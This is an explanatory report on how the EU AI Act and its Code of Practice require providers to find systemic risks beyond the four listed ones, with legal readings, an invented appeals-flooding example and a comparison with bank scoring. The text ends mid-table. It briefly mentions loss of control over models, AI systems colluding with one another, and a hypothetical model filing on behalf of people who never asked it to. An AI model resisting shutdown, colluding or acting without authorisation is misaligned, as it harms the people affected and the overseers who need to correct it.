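# How the EU Code of Practice recognises new systemic AI risks beyond its four listed ones

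## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and the duty to look for unlisted risks

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook that helps AI developers comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most advanced AI models and the large-scale harms they could cause, known in the Act as "systemic risks". Every company that signs the chapter must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which the chapter does not list, using a procedure and some criteria that it provides.

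The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, while a model is the trained component inside it and can be used in thousands of products. The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, covers any model that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many kinds of downstream product. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral all fit this definition. The duties fall on the provider, the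 company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based.

### When a model counts as having systemic risk

Providers of most general-purpose models have fairly light duties: technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the models, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.

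Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 10^23, a hundredth of that amount, as the level at which a model counts as general-purpose. A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risks, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also amend the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

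The AI Act labels a model "with systemic risk" based on its capabilities, using computing power as a proxy. A model can therefore receive the label before anyone has identified a danger it poses. Article 55 then requires the provider to find out what the dangers are.

Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", together with their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. The Code's provisions on finding new risks are all based on the duty to assess and mitigate, which contains no list of risks. This duty covers risks from a model's development, release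 and use, so it begins before release and continues for as long as people use the model.

### The definition, clause by clause

What a provider has to look for depends on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk in one long sentence.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk builds on the word "risk", which Article 3(2) defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act gives no formula for combining the two. A very unlikely event that would kill thousands of people is a risk in this sense, and so is a mild harm that is almost certain to happen. A provider that considers a danger improbable must therefore still consider how severe the harm would be before setting it aside.

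The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. In July 2025 CSET gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models in the systemic-risk class, and newer models have since far surpassed all four. Taken literally, a danger that GPT-4 could already create is no longer specific to high-impact capabilities, however much harm it does, because many ordinary models can now create it too. A more generous reading would include any danger that the most capable models make markedly worse. Article 3 does not define "specific", so the wording alone does not establish which reading is correct, and whether several of the risks proposed for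 the list qualify depends on which one is used.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", because of either the model's reach or its harmful effects. Reach is roughly how many people and businesses use the model, directly or through products built on it. The harmful effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and they can concern fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society as a whole. A model with few users can thus meet the condition if its foreseeable effects are grave enough. Because foreseeable harm counts, a provider cannot wait for the harm to happen first. The Act measures even a threat to public health by its impact on the market because it is internal-market law, and Article 1 gives its purpose as improving how that market functions while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. It is hard to think of a serious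 harm that touches neither health nor safety nor rights nor "society as a whole", so the clause filters risks by their scale and hardly at all by their type.

Last, the impact must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer of a model, through the companies that build on it, to the people who use their products. If a bank, a publisher of school software and a hospital supplier all build on the same model, a flaw in the model can appear in all three products, whereas a flaw in the bank's own code stays with the bank. The wording "can be" means that the possibility of such spread is enough.

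The hardest condition for a new candidate risk to meet is probably that it be specific to high-impact capabilities. Large AI companies have many users, and other firms already build their models into products, so market impact and spread will often be easy to show. Showing that a harm arises specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models is much harder.

The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change these provisions. The regulation took effect on 27 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it postpones the obligations for high-risk AI systems, bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and cuts paperwork for smaller firms. Osborne Clarke's markup shows no change to Articles 3(2), 3(64), 3(65), 51 or 55.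 The most closely related amendment is to Article 56(6), on who assesses whether a code of practice is adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, used to do this together. The Commission now does it, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

### The Code and its signatories

The requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" gives a company about to release a model little guidance, so the Act provides for codes of practice to fill in the detail, including how to identify the type and nature of systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code in a process open to industry, academia and civil society, and it was published on 10 July 2025. The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models,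 while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few whose models are classed as having systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet their obligations, and the European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers that do not sign must show compliance by other means.

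The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET described the Code as offering a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a company which follows the Code also complies with the Act. However, Article 55 reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards, the formal technical standards that are eventually supposed to replace the Code. A company could therefore in principle follow every step of the Code, overlook a serious risk and still be in breach of Article 55. Signing does offer less administrative work and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported an expectation of lighter scrutiny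 and smaller fines.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It separately lists xAI, Elon Musk's company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI announced that decision at the end of July 2025, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The membership has changed somewhat, since the headline of Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* gave a higher count at the start. The total also doesn't show how many companies search for systemic risks. Several signatories are small firms, and providers that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model may choose whether to sign the safety chapter.

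Meta is the only large American developer that openly refused to sign. It complained that the Code holds back innovation and said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as quoted by Newswav. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list. The open-ended duty comes from Article 55 and binds every provider of a model in the systemic-risk class, whether or not it has signed the Code. A company that does not sign avoids only the Code's particular way of carrying out that duty, including its list of risks that a provider must always assess.

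The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Four specified risks and an open duty

The list is in an appendix to the Safety and Security chapter. Samwald and colleagues call its entries "specified systemic risks":

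- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** a model makes it much easier to develop, acquire or use such weapons or materials, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
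- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

A signatory cannot argue that one of the four listed risks falls outside the definition of systemic risk. It must treat all four as identified for every model in the class and analyse each one, even if it concludes that its own model poses little danger.

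The Code's drafters decided that the four listed risks are systemic, and signatories must make the same judgement about any unlisted risk. Measure 2.1 sets out a procedure for this, with nine characteristics to consider. Where the Code's wording is in doubt, signatories undertake to read it in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. But each signatory compiles its own list of candidate risks and decides which of them qualify.

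But the Code gives signatories an incentive not to find unlisted risks. Once a signatory has identified a risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could come about, gather evidence, test the model, estimate probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. It may put the model on the market only if it has judged the risk acceptable. A company that finds nothing beyond the four listed risks avoids this extra work. Outsiders would have trouble telling how hard it had searched, because the results go to the AI Office in a confidential report on each model. CSET points out that signatories need to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, and only as far as is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

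The Code's list of four systemic risks is fixed, but companies must also look for risks outside it. The remaining questions are what conditions an unlisted risk must meet to count as systemic, and whether anyone at a company or the AI Office would notice such a risk when it appeared.

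## The Code's identification procedure and its nine characteristics

Measure 2.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out two ways a risk can become one that a signatory must assess. Point (1) requires the signatory to compile a list of candidate risks, analyse their characteristics and identify which are systemic. Under point (2), the signatory adds the four specified risks without any test.

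### Compiling the candidates

In step (a) of point (1), the signatory lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". At this stage, a risk only has to be possible. Appendix 1.1 gives the signatory five types of risk to work from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These match the kinds of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, Article 3(65).

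Almost any serious harm fits one of the five types, so they do little to guide a search for risks. The examples in the same appendix are more useful. They include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, public mental health, freedom of expression, discrimination, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. They also include illegal, hateful or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Signatories "will draw upon" these examples when they compile their lists. A company is therefore expected to consider environmental risks, for example, but it can decide that they are not systemic and stop there.

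The signatory must take three kinds of information into account:

- **Information that does not depend on a particular model.** Companies can gather it through literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or with members of the public.
- **Information about the model itself and similar models.** At a minimum this includes the results of monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents and near misses.
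- **Information from official bodies.** This means anything relevant that the AI Office, the Scientific Panel or an initiative endorsed by the AI Office, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has published or sent to the company.

Incident reports are probably the most likely way for an unforeseen risk to reach the list. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in *Article 3* as the European Commission publishes it, covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A near miss is a situation in which such an incident could have happened but did not. Because the "similar models" can belong to other companies, one developer's near miss should also turn up in its competitors' searches, if they hear of it.

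The Code is vague about how thoroughly a company must search for risks. Measure 3.1, which lists the search methods, requires a breadth and depth "appropriate for the systemic risk". A company can apply that standard when it is investigating a risk it already has in mind, but a company that doesn't yet know what it is looking for has no risk against which to judge whether its search was broad enough.

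### The three essential characteristics

In step (b), the signatory analyses each candidate risk's nature and sources. Appendix 1.2 divides a risk's nature into three essential and six contributing characteristics. The essential ones repeat the conditions of Article 3(65) almost word for word.

The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, a condition this report calls the specificity test. One possible example is a fraud that a model plans and carries out over several months with little supervision, when weaker models lose track of the plan after a day. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, as faulty tax advice might if a tenth of Europe's small firms relied on it. Finally, the impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. For instance, if a model tends to write the same hidden weakness into code, that weakness can end up in the software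 of thousands of companies and harm their customers.

The Code is slightly clearer than the Act on this last condition. In Article 3(65), "that can be propagated" could grammatically refer to the risk or to its impact. Appendix 1.2 uses the words "said impact", which makes clear that the harmful impact must be able to spread.

### The six contributing characteristics

The contributing characteristics have a looser basis in the Act. Apart from reach, none of them appears in Article 3(65), and the closest source is recital 110. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles that help courts interpret the law but impose no duties of their own. The last column of the table gives the nearest wording in the European Commission's text of *Recital 110*. The examples are invented.

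| Characteristic | Meaning | Example | Nearest wording in recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk grows with model capabilities, or may emerge at their frontier | Each generation of models fabricates more convincing scientific data | Risks "increase with model capabilities" |
| Reach-dependent | The risk grows with the model's reach | A wrong first-aid instruction does more harm with 100 million users than with 1,000 | Risks also increase with "model reach" |
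| High velocity | The risk can materialise faster than anyone can respond | A false report of a bank's failure sets off withdrawals within an hour | None |
| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | A fault in hospital scheduling delays ambulances and then fills emergency wards in nearby towns | An event "could lead to a chain reaction" |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The harm persists, and repairing it takes extraordinary effort, money or time, if anyone can repair it at all | Nobody can make leaked genetic data private again | None |
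| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | One swindler defrauds thousands of pensioners | Models can lower "barriers to entry" |

The chain-reaction clause in recital 110 also gives a rare indication of scale, describing harm that could reach as far as "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". "Domain activity" is unclear but presumably means a sector or field of work. If a disaster in one city can count, a systemic risk does not have to threaten the whole Union at once, although its impact on the Union market must still be significant.

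Speed and irreversibility have no counterpart in the recital, but irreversibility is familiar from other fields. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) collects definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. It identifies four recurring features: the scale of the harm, its possible irreversibility, complexity that lets failures cascade, and collective harm, meaning damage to an institution or a society that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals. The Code's nine characteristics don't include collective harm. A gradual loss of trust in court evidence, for example, would have to qualify under another characteristic, even though the main harm is to the institution.

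### Where the risk comes from

Step (b) also covers the sources of each risk, which the Code defines as factors that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or in combination. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources and is expressly not exhaustive. Fourteen are capabilities, such as long-term planning, operating autonomously and automating AI research. Ten are propensities (tendencies in a model's behaviour), such as discriminatory bias, making things up or "colluding" with other AI systems. The other 13 concern the model's circumstances, including its access to tools, its number of users and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

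The Code lists "hallucination", a model's tendency to present false information as fact, as a propensity, which makes it a source of risk rather than a risk itself. A signatory would still need to work out what harm the false information leads to and apply the identification procedure to that harm. Hacker and colleagues instead read the entry as recognition that hallucination is itself a potential systemic risk. False content does appear among the example risks in Appendix 1.1.

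The list of sources is useful because many harms do not come from a dangerous capability. In preliminary guidance on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), the European Commission refers to the entries on autonomy, planning, tool access, human oversight and interaction with other AI as ways to bring agentic use into a provider's risk management. A company that looked only at dangerous capabilities would miss several of these sources.

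### A decision without a rule

Step (c) is a single instruction to identify, "based on point (b)", the systemic risks stemming from the model. The Code has no scoring system or weights for the nine characteristics, and it sets no threshold for how many must be present or how strongly.

Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails wherever the chapter uses a term that Article 3 of the Act defines. A risk is therefore systemic if and only if it meets all three conditions of Article 3(65), whether or not it has contributing characteristics such as developing quickly or being hard to reverse. Those characteristics can serve only as evidence in doubtful cases. If a harm grows with reach, for instance, that helps to show a significant market impact, and if it cascades, that helps to show that the impact can spread.

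That leaves the signatory to decide how specific, how significant and how widespread a risk must be. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act uses systemic risk as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and so leaves key decisions about its content to the companies. *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI*, from the Chair AI Regulation, a research group in Grenoble, summarises a similar concern raised by the legal scholar Theodoros Karathanasis. He examines whether providers will exploit the ambiguity, and the summary gives the example of a company that concedes a risk is significant but denies that it is "systemic". Step (c) leaves plenty of room for a company to argue this, most easily under the specificity test.

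### What "specific" means

The specificity test has two main readings. On the exclusive reading, a risk counts only if the most advanced models create it and weaker ones do not. On the increase reading, a risk also counts if the most advanced models make it materially worse.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the increase reading on legal grounds. They point out that the exclusive reading, applied to whole categories of risk, could exclude cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism, because older models can already contribute to all of them. The Act defines risk in terms of probability and severity, which are both matters of degree, and recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capabilities. They also consider a much wider reading, under which a risk would qualify if it came from any capability of the most advanced models, including ordinary ones such as writing text. They would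 welcome that result but think the law rules it out. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and computing power, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as they read them, also treat such capabilities as particular to the most advanced models.

The Code's list of specified risks also supports the increase reading. Three of the four descriptions are comparative, referring to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers or "significantly enhancing" a capability for persuasion. The Code evidently does not require a risk to be absent from weaker models.

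However, Appendix 1.2 separately lists dependence on capability as a contributing characteristic, which counts against reading specificity to mean only that a risk rises with capability. On that reading, the Code would treat the same property as essential in one place and merely helpful in another. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to distinguish a gradual rise in risk from a marked gap.

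Suppose someone could measure the expected yearly harm from some misuse of AI. If the figure is 10 with ordinary models and 11 with the most advanced, the risk depends on capability but is hardly specific to the most advanced models. If the figures are 10 and 40, the risk passes the specificity test on the increase reading but fails it on the exclusive reading. If they are 0 and 40, it passes on both. Hacker and colleagues likewise require a significant difference, and accept that a high risk does not qualify if it is roughly equal across models.

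Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how large the gap must be or which weaker models to compare against. A new model may look far more dangerous than one from two years ago but hardly more dangerous than the best model that anyone can download for free. Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which an older model can lose its systemic-risk status as newer models appear, even though its risks and uses have not changed.

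The choice of measure can also decide whether a risk passes the specificity test. Hacker and colleagues cite hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4, both now old models. If the risk is measured by how often models make errors, it falls as they improve and fails the test even on the increase reading. But a better model may present its rarer errors more convincingly, with sources that look sound, so more people act on them and the total harm could rise. Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to treating hallucination as a systemic risk, and much would depend on evidence about how people respond to false answers.

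The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) is also hard to apply to widely used models that are not among the most advanced. *Recital 111*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but that a model should also count as presenting them if it has a significant market impact "due to its reach". The Commission could therefore put a very popular but mediocre model in the systemic-risk class. Its provider would then have to look for risks specific to capabilities that the model may not have, and on a strict reading of the definition could find none.

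### What counts as an impact on the Union market

"Union market" must have a broad meaning for the market condition to filter risks mainly by scale. Hacker and colleagues also describe a narrow reading, which covers only economic and commercial interests. This reading is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market and is the legal basis for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On the narrow reading, widespread false stories about a candidate for office would meet the condition only if someone could show an effect on trade, investment or competition.

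Hacker and colleagues favour the broad reading. They argue that EU law creates the market and limits it with rights, so serious damage to those rights is damage to the market. The Act's aims include protecting fundamental rights, and Article 3(65) describes a market impact "due to" harm to rights or to society. They admit that the wording is inconclusive because it still requires a market impact in addition to the harm, and they would delete that requirement from the Act.

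In practice, the two readings may differ less often than the theory suggests. Most very large-scale harms cost businesses or governments money, so a signatory willing to trace those costs could satisfy the narrow reading too. The choice of reading matters for harms that are grave but hard to price, such as a loss of privacy or a decline in the quality of public debate. It also affects who must supply proof, because on the narrow reading someone has to make an economic case before the company must examine the harm itself.

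### Precaution and purpose

Two of the Code's own recitals favour including doubtful risks. Recital (g) adopts the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Under this recital, signatories should also extrapolate current adoption rates and research trends when they identify systemic risks. For example, if a company's product has two million users and that number doubles every six months, the company should consider what would happen with the 32 million users it would have in two years. It should also consider what its model's successors will probably be able to do.

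Recital (i) calls for a "purposive interpretation", guided by the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so that the chapter remains effective as AI develops. This strengthens the case for the increase reading, because the exclusive reading would defeat that aim for most of the dangers the Code names. The recital also requires signatories to follow any AI Office guidance when interpreting the chapter, so the Office could settle much of the argument about specificity by publishing its view.

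Precaution helps when nobody knows how likely or severe a harm is, but not when the harm is well understood and ordinary models cause it just as often. In that case, the obstacle is the legal condition, not a lack of evidence. Recital (c) also limits precaution by requiring scrutiny in proportion to the risk, so a company can cite it to justify a brief look at an unlikely candidate.

Legal scholars have only begun to analyse these provisions. In April 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The commentary starts with Chapter V, which contains Articles 51 and 55, and sets out the strongest arguments on each side where the text is ambiguous. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit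 of more than one reasonable interpretation". Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret them authoritatively.

### What follows once a signatory identifies a risk

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory develops scenarios of how each identified risk could occur. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". The signatory then uses the scenarios in its analysis, which ends in an estimate of the risk. That estimate can be as simple as "moderate" or "critical", or can combine a percentage range with a range of damage in euros.

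The tests under Measure 3.2 must include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour or emergent properties without a fixed set of questions. Such testing seems well suited to discovering new risks, but the Code requires it only for risks that the signatory has already identified, in order to understand them better. Evaluators may still happen to find an unidentified risk while studying something else, and the signatory can then use the findings as information about the model in the next round of identification.

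The signatory must next decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For an unlisted risk, Measure 4.1(1)(b) allows "other appropriate" criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This exception makes sense for harms that come from a model's tendencies or its number of users, which don't correspond to increasing levels of skill. The exception also weakens the exclusive reading of the specificity test. If every systemic risk arose solely from capabilities that weaker models lack, capability tiers would nearly always be suitable, and the exception would have little purpose.

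The exception could also allow vague criteria, because the Code expressly requires tiers to be measurable but does not repeat that requirement for the alternative criteria. For an unlisted risk, a company could adopt a standard such as "adequate safeguards for vulnerable users" and then judge for itself whether it had met that standard. It must still add a safety margin and justify the criterion in its Framework, the standing document on how it manages systemic risk.

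The last stage is documentation. Under Measure 7.3(1)(a), the Model Report that goes to the AI Office must describe how the signatory searched for risks of the five types, even if it found none. The Code also requires signatories to describe the systemic risks they did identify, with a justification. It does not explicitly require them to list the candidates they rejected or to give reasons for each rejection. However, they must keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. An official who suspected that a company had dismissed a risk too easily could therefore ask how it had reached that decision, but only if the official had already thought of the risk.

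### An invented candidate, step by step

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that can conduct a whole appeal against an official decision without help. It can read the decision, find grounds for a challenge, fill in and submit the forms, and answer the authority's questions. The candidate risk is that automated appeals will bring tribunals and planning offices to a standstill.

In step (a), the risk fits two of the five types. It affects society as a whole and also fundamental rights, because people who wait years for a hearing lose effective access to justice. It is not among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so the company has to find it through its own search. Court statistics show a sudden rise in filings, and the company's usage data show that customers are selling automated appeals. A regional planning office closed its online portal for three days after receiving 40,000 objections,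 which the company treats as a near miss. This evidence is more than enough to put the risk on the company's list.

In step (b), the company runs 20 simulated cases. A weaker model that is already widely available completes one appeal unaided, and the new model completes 14. Firms that sell legal services build on the company's models, so the impact can spread through the value chain. Late permits and unpaid debts harm businesses, which satisfies even the narrow reading of market impact. Most of the contributing characteristics are also present: the risk grows with capability and reach, a flood of appeals can arrive within days, delays at one office hold up housing and energy projects elsewhere, and a single claims firm could cause all of this. The harm is easier to reverse, since authorities could clear the backlog by hiring more staff. The sources of the risk include long-term planning,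 access to tools, high-volume operation and a tendency to invent legal citations.

The result of step (c) depends on the reading of "specific". On the exclusive reading, the company can point out that people already use weaker models to mass-produce objections, so the most advanced models do not create the risk. It then drops the candidate, describes its search process in the Model Report and does nothing further. But the company could instead describe the risk more narrowly, as a flood of appeals that run from start to finish without human help. Weaker models can barely do that, so the same danger might qualify even on the exclusive reading. The outcome therefore depends on how narrowly the company chooses to describe the risk.

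On the increase reading, the candidate qualifies because the rise from one completed appeal to 14 is large. If the weaker model had completed 13 appeals, the candidate would probably fail on both readings, even though the tribunals would be no better off.

Once the company identifies the risk, it writes scenarios. In one, a claims firm files appeals in bulk for profit, and in another, a political group tries to paralyse a regulator. The company then tests the model in a copy of a filing portal, leaving some sessions open-ended. Evaluators find that the model sometimes files on behalf of people who never asked it to. The company rates the probability as high and the severity as moderate.

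Capability tiers suit this risk poorly, because the capability that lets someone flood a tribunal with filings also helps an honest person with a good case. The company instead uses Measure 4.1(1)(b) and accepts the risk only if limits on filings per customer withstand attempts to evade them. If the limits fail, the company must strengthen them, restrict the feature or delay the release, then repeat the assessment. The Model Report records the search, the scenarios, the test results and the reasons for release.

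### A dangerous model outside the procedure

These steps apply only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a protein model that seems to fall outside the rules for this reason. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which lets researchers design proteins that do not exist in nature. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is free to download.

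Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they did not test them experimentally. Other researchers they cite doubt that current biological tools add much to the real danger, because an attacker would still need materials, skills and a laboratory.

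Even if ESM3 is as dangerous as feared, the Act's duties on systemic risk probably do not apply to it. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3 neither receives nor produces human language. The guidelines also exclude models that specialise in a field such as weather, and a protein model looks similar. The Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if it is below the threshold of 10^25 operations, and the criteria for doing so mention biological sequences as a type of input, but this power covers only general-purpose models.

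Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version of ESM3 was trained with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. For the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report, this gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, well below the guidelines' threshold of 10^23. This version, which anyone can download, would then miss the guidelines' criterion on computing power as well as the one on language, and the gap would be wider than they describe.

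ESM3 could arguably still be included. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires generality but does not mention language. Another recital suggests that models with at least a billion parameters and broad training on large amounts of data should count. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the Commission could accept generality within biology as sufficient and designate ESM3. They also recommend revising the non-binding guidelines, and discuss amending the Act or using other laws, such as export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

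For now, the provider of a model that can contribute to biological harm may have no duty under Article 55 to assess that harm, even though it comes first on the Code's list of specified risks. The Code covers such models only indirectly. If a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class can use ESM3 as a tool, its provider has to consider the combination, because Appendix 1.3 lists access to other AI models as a source of risk. That assessment does not cover someone who downloads ESM3 and runs it on its own.

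## Financial regulation: how banks came to be judged systemic

In finance, "systemic risk" has long meant the danger that one institution's failure will spread to others linked to it and damage the wider economy. If a large bank cannot repay what it owes to other banks, those banks take losses and lend less. Firms that never dealt with the failed bank may then be unable to borrow for wages or supplies.

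Hacker and colleagues write that the concept of systemic risk gained prominence after the Great Depression, when local bank failures set off others. Economists formalised it in the 1980s and 1990s, and it reached policymakers most notably through the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, distinguishes the breakdown of a whole system from the breakdown of its parts.

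### The definition in EU law

After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch over the financial system as a whole. Its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010*, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in ..." that could seriously damage both the real economy (production and jobs outside finance) and the functioning of the internal market. Since a 2019 amendment, the damage to the real economy can be limited to a single member state.

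The regulation makes the Board itself responsible for identifying and prioritising these risks. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and nobody on its General Board may hold a position in the financial industry. The Board develops indicators of systemic risk together with the European supervisory authorities and can issue warnings and recommendations.

### Size, substitutes and connections

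In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for guidance on which parts of the financial system were systemically important. The response was *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), written by staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF); the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks; and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

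Their definition requires a disruption to financial services that could seriously harm the real economy. A fall in share prices that makes millions of people poorer is therefore systemic only if it also disrupts a service such as lending. The reason for regulating is that each institution manages its own risks and returns but has little incentive to consider what its failure would cost everyone else.

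IMF, BIS and FSB proposed three main criteria:

- **Size:** how large a volume of financial services the institution provides.
- **Lack of substitutes:** how hard it would be for others to provide the same services if the institution failed. A firm that settles trades can be vital to the markets even if few other institutions have lent it money.
- **Interconnectedness:** how far distress at the institution would make distress at others more likely, through loans, contracts and other links.

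Three "contributing factors" also help to identify vulnerable institutions: heavy borrowing, assets that are hard to sell quickly, and complexity. But a small, isolated bank is not systemic just because it is complex, for example. The Code distinguishes essential from contributing characteristics in much the same way.

The IMF, BIS and FSB did not want a sharp line between systemic and non-systemic institutions. They expected whether an institution is systemic to vary with the state of the economy, since in bad times even a minor failure can destroy confidence. They noted that many small institutions can be as dangerous as one large one if they hold similar assets and fail together. They also warned that publishing very specific criteria would encourage firms to game them.

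### How the Basel Committee scores banks

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, nevertheless turned these ideas into a score. The FSB used the Committee's method to choose an initial group of banks in November 2011 (FSB, *2025 list of global systemically important banks*, 2025). The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, keep size, interconnectedness and substitutability and add complexity and cross-border activity. Each of the five categories counts for 20% of the score.

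Supervisors collect 13 indicators from a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. For each indicator, they divide each bank's figure by the sample total and multiply by 10,000. This gives the bank's share in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a bank with a 3% share scores 300. They then average the indicators within each of five categories, weighting substitutability slightly differently, and average the five category scores.

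The 2019 version of the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, which had 12 indicators, includes a worked example with an invented bank:

| Category | The bank's share of the sample total | Category score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.5% of total exposures | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 3% of claims on other financial firms, 1.25% of debts to them, 2% of securities outstanding | 208.3 |
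| Substitutability | 5% of payments, 20% of assets held for clients, 0.1% of securities underwriting | 836.7, capped at 500 |
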